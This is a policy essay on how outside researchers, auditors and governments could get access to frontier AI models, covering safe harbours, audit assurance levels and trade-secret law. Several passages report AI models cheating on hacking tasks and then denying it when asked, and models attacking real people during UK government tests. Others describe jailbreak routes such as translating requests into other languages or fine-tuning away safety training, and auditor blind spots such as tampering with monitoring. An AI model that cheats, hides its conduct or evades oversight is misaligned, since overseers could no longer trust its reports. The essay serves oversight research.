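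| Who decides | A public access office, advised by outside scientists. The developer may raise security concerns but has no veto. |
| Models covered | Released models, models that the developer's staff already use internally, and retired models for two years. |
| Level of access | Only what the question needs: items from AL1 for behaviour, AL2 for what a misused model could do, AL3 for internal workings. The office also sets the number of queries and the computing power. Nobody gets a copy of the weights. |
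| Deadlines | The office decides within 30 working days. The developer opens access within 20 more and keeps it open for at least 20. |
| Publication | Researchers decide what to publish. The developer has 20 working days to request specific cuts, and the office rules on them. |
| Security | Researchers work through a monitored interface or in a secure room at the developer. The developer cannot see their test questions. |
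| Cost | The developer pays for the interface and a member of staff to help. Researchers pay for computing at cost, with public grants for those who cannot. |
| Appeal | Either side may go to an independent tribunal, which rules within 20 working days. |
| Penalties | A developer that obstructs or retaliates pays a fine based on its turnover. Researchers who leak material lose access and may face prosecution. |

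The eligibility rule resembles the EU's law on platform data, which lets researchers anywhere in the world apply for data if they belong to a non-profit institution and study systemic risks to the Union (*Post-Post-API Age*, 2025). Such a rule would exclude most of the *Reasoning Theater* team, who worked at a company, and Mozilla warns that a definition based on research organisations can also exclude people at advocacy groups. Non-profit status does not guarantee independence either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces financial and staffing ties between the industry and many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. Bak-Coleman also objects that the employment check in the AEF-1 standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, so applicants would have to declare these under this proposal.

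The statute covers unreleased models because some dangers arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. For security, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) suggested secure rooms on the developer's campus and an interface that allows deep study of a model without handing over its weights. Hiding the test questions from the developer protects the researchers. *Position: Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary* (2025) argues that people cannot fully trust an evaluation if the evaluators have no privacy from the developer, because the developer might prepare its model for the test. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

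### The university team applies

On day 1, the university team that wants to test a closed model's written reasoning sends the access office its plan, its declarations and an explanation of why open-weight models are not enough. Boppana and colleagues have tested two open-weight models, but their results may not hold for the closed model that the public uses.

The office decides by day 30. It grants access only to the raw reasoning, token probabilities and activations that the test requires. The developer objects that rivals could use the raw reasoning to train a competing model. The worry is reasonable, since Goyal and colleagues note that people can copy a model's abilities even through an ordinary API. The office therefore orders the raw text to stay on the developer's machines and lets the team take away only scores and a few excerpts.

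The developer must open access by day 50. By then the team has written its code and tried it on DeepSeek-R1. Mozilla describes a similar method, in which auditors build their test on a mock system, the developer runs it on the real one, and the auditors download the results. Leaving the activations on the developer's system is also practical because they take up so much space. For a model with 80 layers and 8,000 activations per layer for each token, 1,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would produce 1.28 trillion numbers, or about 2.6 terabytes at two bytes per number. The probes and their scores take up a tiny fraction of that.

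The research interface might serve a slightly different model from the one customers use, a risk Mozilla raises. The office can send identical questions to both and compare the answers, which would reveal large differences but might miss small ones.

Suppose the team finishes on day 90 and finds that, on many questions, the model's answer was fixed internally long before it appeared in the written reasoning. The developer asks the team to cut the details of which layers held the answer, and also the conclusion that people should not rely on the written reasoning to monitor the model. The office allows the first cut as a trade secret but rejects the second, because the conclusion is embarrassing but reveals nothing about how to build the model. The team can publish around day 110, or around day 130 if the developer appeals and loses. That is about six months after the application, so the developer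 may have replaced the model by then. In that case, others could repeat the test only because the law requires retired models to stay available.

### Why private researchers and not only the state?

The fifth premise requires a check by people the company did not choose, and government inspectors would meet that requirement. People who live beside a chemical plant bear its risks, but they rely on inspectors and cannot demand to inspect it themselves. Danger to the public seems to justify public oversight, but it is harder to see why it would give a particular university a right of access to OpenAI's models.

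Defenders can answer that a right to study models would exist for the public's benefit, not the researchers'. Freedom-of-information laws similarly let journalists demand official records because the public benefits when people outside government can examine them. But the case for the right then depends on its results. If inspectors found the same problems and told the public about them, there would be little reason for a separate right.

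Defenders of a legal right of access also have to show that governments are likely to miss problems or keep them quiet, and they have some evidence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is meant to be independent. The administration has also withheld its framework for testing models from researchers. Mozilla argues that a single body such as a safety institute would become a bottleneck and lack the range of expertise needed. In 2024 Britain's safety institute could not get early access to some models despite companies' promises, although this is a better argument for giving legal powers to inspectors than to universities.

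This evidence is enough to reject a state monopoly on testing, but the state would still have a role, because the access office in the outline is a public body. The office could check researchers' identities, conflicts of interest and security, but it could not set their questions or stop them from publishing unwelcome findings. A government that wanted to protect a favoured company could still appoint timid officials, so the strength of the right would depend on the tribunal that hears appeals.

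### Rationing a right that thousands could claim

Deep access uses staff time, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that it can strain a developer. If an AL3 project takes two weeks of an engineer's time, a developer that provides ten engineers can support about 250 projects a year. With 2,000 qualified applicants, only one in eight would get a place.

Most questions do not need AL3, which helps shorten the queue. Goyal and colleagues found that researchers estimating a model's fairness gained more from extra queries and computing power than from deeper access, though access was decisive for catching a developer that reported false outputs. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* offers another way to shorten it, since any number of people could study a small released analog of the closed model.

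Some deep projects would still have to compete for places. A committee that ranks proposals can put urgent questions first, but it may favour well-known groups and familiar ideas. A lottery among qualified applicants avoids this but gives a trivial project the same chance as an important one. The office could award most places on merit and the rest by lot. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) narrows access as a model's potential for harm grows, which would tighten the limit for the most capable systems and leave the fewest people checking the models that most need it.

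Defenders reply that developers already ration access, often without explaining how they choose. A public office would publish its criteria, give reasons and let applicants appeal. That would be an improvement, but seven out of eight applicants would get only a fair decision, not access. The statute should therefore state how many places each developer must provide. A company can plan for 250 places a year, but a duty to give access to every qualified applicant could put it in breach of the law within months.

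## The case for protecting researchers from lawsuits and account bans only

A safe harbour from lawsuits and account bans could protect thousands of researchers at the same time, because it covers only what they can already do with an ordinary account, whereas researchers would have to wait their turn for deep access.

The best-known proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024), asked developers to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith or close their accounts. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.) Its 23 authors called these protections a minimum and wrote that rigorous testing also needs deep access. A legislature would still have some good reasons to enact only the minimum.

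### What the terms forbid

To test whether a model will write malware, a researcher has to ask it for malware. Developers' usage policies generally forbid such requests, whatever the reason for them, and the company can close the account or take legal action if the researcher breaks the policy. When Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers' policies in early 2024, they found that only three (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney) offered a way to appeal against enforcement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already offered some legal protection, but mainly for finding conventional security holes, such as a way into other people's accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith.

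A researcher who loses an account usually loses access for all their other work too. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that some also worry about hurting their chances of a job at the company. According to the paper, researchers respond by choosing milder tests or sharing findings only with close contacts. Many work on Meta's Llama 2 because they can run it on their own machines, where nobody can ban them. If this is common, closed models get less scrutiny than their popularity warrants. But the evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who acknowledge that it leaves out anyone who was deterred from doing the research at all.

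The legal threat comes mainly from two American statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use their computers without authorisation, although it is unclear how the Act applies to attacks on AI models. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works, with exemptions for some research. In 2022 the Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that policy does not stop companies from suing. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

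### How many cases are public

Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, describing only one case. Reid Southen, an artist and one of Longpre's co-authors, had reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

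A second case followed in September 2024, when OpenAI launched its o1 models and hid their raw reasoning. Some users tried to extract it, and the company emailed them warnings to stop or lose access. 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* reports that Marco Figueroa of Mozilla received one and complained that the jailbreaks were for research.

In the third case, from August 2026, five researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI had revoked their access to its programme for vetted security specialists, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI blamed a technical error and told one researcher that the fault was on its side.

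Public reports therefore describe three cases, and Longpre and colleagues kept an unknown number of others anonymous. Only one of the three is from 2025 or 2026, and it may have been an accident. None of the reports on these three cases mentions a lawsuit. The closest thing to one came when OpenAI, trying to get the New York Times's copyright suit dismissed, argued that the newspaper's research on its model amounted to hacking. But the Times was already suing OpenAI, so this is a poor guide to how the company would treat a university.

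Such a short list is weak evidence either way, because researchers who avoid risky tests don't get banned, and those who are banned may keep quiet about it. But Longpre and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and academics publish many jailbreak studies. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre reply that much of this work comes from labs with direct connections to the companies, and that thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. They give no figures for how many hold back.

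Automated monitoring may now be a greater threat to researchers than a hostile company. OpenAI warns API customers that its cybersecurity safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research and limit access while it reviews the activity. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still requires users who pass vetting to follow the company's usage policies.

### The two promises and the researchers' duties

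Under the legal half of the proposal, a company would publish a commitment to treat good-faith testing as authorised and to make no claim under either statute. It would waive any terms that forbid the testing, and if someone else sued the researcher, it would say publicly that the research was done in good faith. The company would no longer be the sole judge of good faith, because researchers could justify their conduct in court. But a company cannot waive the criminal law. A researcher who got an image generator to produce illegal images might still face prosecution, so Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments protect such research separately.

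The technical half covers account bans and, according to the authors' post for the Knight Institute, other enforcement such as limits on the number of requests. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It could not restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests, and it would have to reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended.

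A safety researcher and a criminal may send the same prompts, so developers need a way to tell them apart. Longpre and colleagues suggest two. Universities or non-profit bodies could vet researchers in advance, give them access under the institution's own API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has used the University of Michigan as a similar intermediary for research on its social media data. Alternatively, researchers could register their plans beforehand, including any forbidden topics they intended to test, and appeal to an independent reviewer if the company suspended them. They suggest a time limit of about 30 days for appeals. If a developer suspended 50,000 accounts in a month and 100 of them belonged to registered researchers, its staff would need to look closely only at those 100.

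In return, researchers would test only the systems that the policy covers and avoid disrupting the service. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would have to stop testing, report the flaw at once and delete any copies of the data.

The legal promise protects anyone who follows these rules, but the draft criteria for excusing a suspended account are narrower and include affiliation with a recognised academic or research institution. Southen, the only researcher whose suspension the paper describes, might well not have met that requirement.

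### From an open letter to HackerOne's framework

An open letter published with the paper eventually drew over 350 signatories. They included academics, journalists, artists and lawyers, and the companies they addressed included Meta, OpenAI and Google (ETCentric, *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*). The signatories also asked companies to let independent reviewers handle researchers' applications, so that developers would not choose their own evaluators (quoted in DailyAI, *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations*, 2024). OpenAI had already responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the scope was still unclear, according to the paper.

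Supporters soon turned to governments. In June 2024 Klyman and colleagues, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, said several companies had told them they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. Klyman's group asked Congress to cover generative AI in the safe harbour for social media research in the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. They also wanted the Pentagon to pay for reports of unsafe model behaviour as well as security flaws. In February 2025 six of the paper's authors concluded in a Stanford HAI brief that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection, and called a safe harbour a top priority for policymakers.

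A 2025 follow-up paper with 34 authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, no longer relied on companies to volunteer safe harbours. It recommended that governments require providers to offer them, as Farid Johnson explains in *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*. It also called for a shared system for reporting flaws, because researchers often report a flaw to only one developer when several firms' models have it.

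On January 20, 2026, HackerOne released the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard version of the legal promise that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report good-faith researchers who test its own AI systems, and gives them a limited exemption from its terms of service. Copying a model to build a competing product may fall outside good faith. *Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's guide for customers, adds that a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection afterwards. However, adopting the statement does not commit a company to letting researchers keep their accounts.

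HackerOne (2026) named no adopters when it announced the framework, and it mentioned Anthropic, General Motors and Uber only as customers. The AI safe harbour field is blank in the May 2026 version of Anthropic's bug bounty terms on HackerOne. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their security research programmes, and neither company answered its request for comment. HackerOne calls its older framework for ordinary software "widely adopted" and now turns it on by default for new programmes, but pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a count by a developer of security tools, found it in only 171 of 590 programmes (29%).

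| | Longpre and colleagues | HackerOne | Anthropic's main bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of model behaviour | Included | Included | Excluded, including jailbreaks |
| Lawsuits | Company promises not to sue | Company promises not to sue | Company promises not to sue |
| Account bans | Reasonable efforts to avoid them, with appeal and reinstatement | Limited exemption from terms of service, no promise about accounts | No promise |
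| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Not the company alone | Anthropic alone |
| Publication of flaws | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | Not specified | After written confirmation from Anthropic |

Anthropic and OpenAI both invite some tests of their models' behaviour. In its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic seeks "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, against models with its stricter safeguards. OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bounty that covers, among other things, attacks that hijack a user's AI agent at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological weapons. These programmes let outsiders investigate problems the companies have chosen, while a general safe harbour would also protect researchers who choose their own.

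### Reasons to stop there

Protecting researchers from lawsuits and account bans would require little work from developers. They would have to review some suspensions, but they would not have to build a research interface or lend engineers to outsiders. Universities could do some of the vetting.

Protecting researchers only from lawsuits and account bans would also let companies keep their trade secrets and model weights private. A spy posing as a researcher would see only what other customers see. Longpre and colleagues argue that the legal promise would not help criminals either, because a court would look at what the person had done. This argument is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less so for bans, which companies use to stop harm in progress. Someone with a protected account could finish a cyberattack before a reviewer had examined the case.

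Klyman and colleagues go further and write that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", since foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. Models with powerful hacking abilities have made that claim harder to defend than it was in 2024. A statute could reduce the danger by letting companies suspend an account immediately, and could protect the researcher by guaranteeing a quick appeal.

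Software companies have offered similar protection for years. GitHub, which hosts code for other developers, promises to take no legal action over accidental or good-faith breaches of its bug bounty rules. The precedent suggests that companies can operate under such promises, but AI research doesn't always fit the same procedure. A software flaw usually has a fix, so the researcher reports it, waits for the repair and then publishes. OpenAI considers flaws outside its safety bounty's listed categories only if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A finding that a model's written reasoning often fails to match its computation would probably not qualify. Waiting 90 days to publish such a finding would not give the developer anything specific to repair.

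### What the university team would gain

With a safe harbour, the university team could try to extract a model's raw reasoning without risking a warning like Figueroa's. The team might also earn a reward, since OpenAI's safety bounty covers outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning. But OpenAI presumably wants those reports so that it can stop the leak, and the team needs the reasoning to stay available. A safe harbour also wouldn't give the team the model's activations.

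Longpre and colleagues answer that if companies offer deeper access, broader participation will still require protection from bans. A team with access to activations would have little security if the developer could close its account after an embarrassing result. This is a good argument for including a safe harbour in any stronger law, but not for limiting the law to one.

A better reason for stopping at these protections is that researchers have learned a lot without special access. They found that translating a request into a less widely used language could get it past GPT-4's safeguards, and that models already in public use could leak their training data. They also showed that customers could undo a model's safety training by fine-tuning it through the developer's API. But this work depended on what companies chose to sell, and a safe harbour would not stop a developer from withdrawing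 a feature from all its customers, as OpenAI is doing with self-serve fine-tuning.

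## The case for access through governments and accredited auditors

A law could require developers to give access to government testers and a limited number of approved auditors, rather than to every qualified researcher. Developers could not withdraw this access. The testers and auditors would see far more than customers do and keep most of it confidential. The EU AI Office already has powers of roughly this kind.

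The fullest plan for auditor access is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI wrote with 47 co-authors. It relies less on compulsion than some supporters would like. Governments would start by requiring audits of the AI they buy for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. The plan discusses a general legal requirement for audits but does not commit to one. Several co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but might also gain business from the plan.

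### What auditors would examine

Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

The plan has auditors examine the whole company because a test of one model can be accurate and still mislead. Even if auditors find that a public chat product reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks, the company's staff may be using a version with fewer safeguards and more tools, or the company may loosen a filter the week after the test. Auditors would therefore also look at how the company makes decisions and uses its computing hardware.

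Hardware records can expose work that a company did not report. A company that runs 100,000 chips for 30 days has 72 million chip-hours to account for. If its declared training, research and customer traffic added up to 60 million, auditors would ask about the other 12 million. Idle chips or an undisclosed model might explain the gap.

The plan grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence people can place in the conclusions. These levels are separate from the Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues.

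| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, raw reasoning, token probabilities, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, computing records, interviews across the company | Sophisticated fraud, hidden training runs |
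| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved, and METR's review of an Anthropic risk report was among the first audits to reach it. The plan recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-3 might become feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by the end of that year, if investment began soon. Full access to a model's internals comes only at AAL-3, so a law that adopted the recommended levels would not yet guarantee it even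 to auditors.

### Why approved bodies might see more

Companies already show financial auditors and prospective buyers information that they would never publish. An AI auditor with similar duties of confidentiality could read an unredacted safety report and tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable. An auditor who leaked material could face a lawsuit and professional sanctions, which makes the promise of confidentiality more credible. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

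Some tests also require classified information. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is accurate, a tester has to know the right answer, which may be secret. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group of experts from the Defense and Energy departments, the National Security Agency and other agencies for such tests. A university would struggle to assemble the same experts, and many of them could not share what they know with the university.

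Supporters also argue that experts are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time on evaluating frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo 15 to 20. But scarcity is a weak reason to exclude academics and a better one to supervise them, because universities employ many of the people who could fill the gap. The plan itself proposes training professors, postdocs and graduate students as auditors.

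### Who approves the auditors and who pays them

After accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and his co-authors want a similar non-profit body for AI. It would write standards for a government to approve, accredit auditors, and fine them or revoke their accreditation for bad work. Its inspectors could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusions match. Auditors would need a basic qualification, and additional ones for specialisms such as biosecurity.

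Auditors who depend on a company's fees may go easy on it. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an unfavourable audit put both fees at risk. Congress later restricted such arrangements, but inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board still find careless audits and box-ticking.

The problem could be worse in AI because there are so few frontier developers. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their firm's annual fees. An auditor with only frontier developers as clients would need at least ten of them, paying equal fees, to stay within the 10% limit, or seven to stay within 15%. It could take on other kinds of client, but according to the plan, AI may still need a higher threshold.

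The plan proposes that someone other than the audited company pay, such as insurers, large customers or a regulator-run fund financed by a levy on the industry. It does not specify which, although it rules out payment by the audited company at AAL-3 and above. A levy would work best if the regulator also assigned the auditors. Otherwise a company could still punish a strict auditor by hiring another one next time.

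### Britain's record as a tester

Governments have tested frontier models since 2023, mostly by agreement with the developers. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. It has over 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million. Tests by the institute and its American counterpart have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This is probably the best evidence that official testers can be useful.

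The institute also publishes more than most official testers. In July 2026 it reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked.

The AI Security Institute's own tests have gone wrong too. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that OpenAI and Anthropic models had attacked real people and organisations during the institute's tests. The institute had given the AI agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. The institute said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of the work.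 A government tester is evidently not safe by default, although this one did publish an account of its failure.

In September, Anthropic for the first time released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the British until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited by Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A legal duty to submit models would have helped with Mythos 5.1. It would be less reliable if the White House turned its request into an order, because the order would create the same conflict of laws that a European right of access might.

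### How Washington redirected its own testers

The American centre is a warning that governments can redirect their own testers. It began as the AI Safety Institute, but in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of "censorship and regulations" and said innovators would no longer be "limited by these standards". Hurel and colleagues describe the new mandate as focused on national security, including foreign influence through the AI systems of America's adversaries.

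The administration intervened more directly in April 2026, when the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would submit models for testing before release, then deleted the details from its website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

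After officials paused the centre's public reports in June, Republican Senator Budd wrote to ask them to let publication resume (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, demanded an explanation for the leadership changes and the block on publication. By November the centre had been renamed again, to CAISSI, but still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

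The centre kept testing. Khanna's letter cites a preliminary evaluation that the centre carried out with the British institute. It found that the safeguards on the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Without closing the centre, officials were able to change its priorities and restrict what it could publish.

Supporters of accredited auditors reply that this is why the work should be mostly private. Brundage and his co-authors would let several governments appoint and remove members of the oversight board, so that no single administration could control it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a narrower proposal for the US government's own tests of hacking ability. Because the National Security Agency's director both sets and applies the standard, it would bring in federally funded research centres such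 as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. But the Defense Department would choose these assessors and already funds them through contracts, so they would be less independent of the White House than of AI companies.

### Secret findings and a short list of questions

Auditors with more access may be able to publish less of what they find. Under the plan, a company's board and senior executives receive the full report, as do regulators in some cases. The public gets a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. A reader who learns only that the auditor "found the risk to be low" cannot check the reasoning, and other scientists cannot build on the work. People may also read too much into a favourable result. Many already believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance and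 have a poor record of catching deliberate deception.

The plan calls for auditors to publish their scope, level of assurance and conclusions in a standard form, and for an arbitrator to settle disputes over redactions. Britain's results on cheating show that a tester can publish an unwelcome finding without releasing a model's internals. But governments do not always disclose what they could. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to produce key documents even after reaching an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them. A law that relies on confidential access should therefore require publication and let someone outside the government enforce that requirement.

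A short list of approved bodies also limits which questions anyone asks. Outside assessments that use non-public information already concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and hacking risks, and on deception. Auditors who measure a company against existing standards may overlook dangers those standards don't cover. The plan would let auditors choose their methods and widen an investigation as they go. It also calls for a large and varied pool of auditors, and for safe harbours for researchers outside that pool.

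These measures would help during an audit, but a researcher with an unusual hypothesis would still have to persuade an auditor to test it. A statute could reduce this problem by reserving part of each audit for questions from outside researchers. The auditor could run the tests, so the researchers would not need access themselves.

### What the university team would gain

The university team could not demand access under this approach, but it might get work as a subcontractor. The plan lets people without accreditation do limited technical jobs under a lead auditor, and the team's test would help an auditor who wanted to rely on a model's written reasoning. The team could get raw reasoning and token probabilities at AAL-1 and some activations at AAL-2, but it might have to wait for AAL-3 to get activations from every layer.

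The lead auditor would decide whether to include the test, and confidentiality rules would limit what the team could publish. If the auditor ran the test without them, the team members might learn from the public summary that the written reasoning was unreliable, but not how often or on which kinds of question it failed. They would need those details to compare the closed model with DeepSeek-R1.

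## The case for leaving access to the developers

Auditors with legal powers and researchers with a right of access could both insist on seeing a model that its developer would rather keep closed. Developers have reasons to object besides fear of embarrassment, and some would apply even to a well-drafted law.

The nearest thing to a joint industry position comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) favours outside testing "where appropriate", with developers choosing the assessors, timing and depth. It does not discuss a legal duty. The legal objections come mainly from a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and from scholars of trade secrets.

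### Weights as trade secrets

Developers have few legal ways to protect a model other than trade secrecy. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author, whereas a mathematical process produces a model's weights. Patents cover specific inventions, but most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how. Trade secret law protects information that a company keeps secret and that is valuable because rivals don't have it. Unlike patent protection, this protection ends once the information is public.

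But a company can share a trade secret and keep its rights. It loses them when it discloses the secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential, so employees who have that duty can work with it every day. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI cites its confidentiality agreements, time limits and role-based access restrictions as proof that its training data remain secret. Researchers in a monitored room could accept the same restrictions.

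If access is supervised, no copy leaves the developer and the security holds, the fear of losing the weights is a weak legal objection. But researchers could still learn valuable information without a copy, such as how a model was trained. Even *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for much more outside scrutiny, accepts that many safety details are "legitimately confidential". The need to protect such information is a good reason for the limits on access and publication in the draft statute outlined earlier.

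### Monsanto's pesticide data

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell its pesticides. Congress later allowed the agency to use one company's data when assessing a rival's product, and to disclose safety data to members of the public. Monsanto sued, and the Supreme Court's ruling depended on what protection the law gave the data when the company submitted each set.

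| When Monsanto submitted the data | Secrecy under the statute | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise about safety data | No taking |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Explicit protection for data designated as trade secrets | Reuse or disclosure could be a taking if compensation fell short |
| From October 1, 1978 | Reuse and disclosure allowed on stated terms | No taking |

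The Court asked whether the government had upset a "reasonable investment-backed expectation". From October 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and submitted its data anyway because it wanted to sell pesticides. The Court wrote that a voluntary submission in exchange for the advantages of registration "can hardly be called a taking" if the company knows the conditions and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Before 1972 the statute was silent, and the Court did not read that silence as a promise, especially in an industry that had long attracted public concern and regulation. Monsanto had a possible claim only because of the explicit guarantee in force between 1972 and October 1978.

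Even that claim was for compensation from the federal government, and because Monsanto could seek it, the Supreme Court set aside a lower court's order blocking the disclosure rules. The lower court had also thought that the public could rely on the EPA's approval of a pesticide without seeing the data, but the Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide whether the public needed to see it. A court following this reasoning would be unlikely to strike down a research right merely because government inspectors could do the same work.

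### A right announced in advance

Suppose Congress passed a law in 2027 requiring companies that sell frontier models in 2028 or later to give approved researchers access to them. A developer that released a model in 2028 would know the terms, as Monsanto did after 1978. Its legal position would be weaker than Monsanto's in one respect, because the researchers would be bound by confidentiality and the public would see only their findings.

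A legal right of access would be harder to apply to models already on sale in 2027. xAI argues in its motion that it began investing in early 2023, before California proposed the disclosure law it is challenging, and had no reason to expect to lose its secrets. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, replies that AI regulation was at an early stage and that companies could not reasonably assume none would follow. But Hattingh accepts that a condition on entering a market is harder to defend when it applies to products already sold, since the company can no longer refuse the condition by staying out. A legislature could avoid much of this dispute by covering only models released after a stated date.

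The draft statute would also cover models that only a developer's staff use. *Monsanto* gives less support for requiring access to these models, because the developer gets no permission to sell anything in return. Congress would probably need another justification, such as the danger to outsiders that the break-in at Hugging Face demonstrated.

The confidentiality promise needs careful drafting too. Musser suggests that a law requiring companies to submit information should not promise to keep it secret permanently, so that the government can publish it later if necessary. But a law on supervised research has to promise some secrecy, or the developer could lose its trade secret. As with the 1972–1978 data, Congress could have to pay if it broke that promise. The law should therefore state from the start which findings researchers may publish.

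### The right to keep people out

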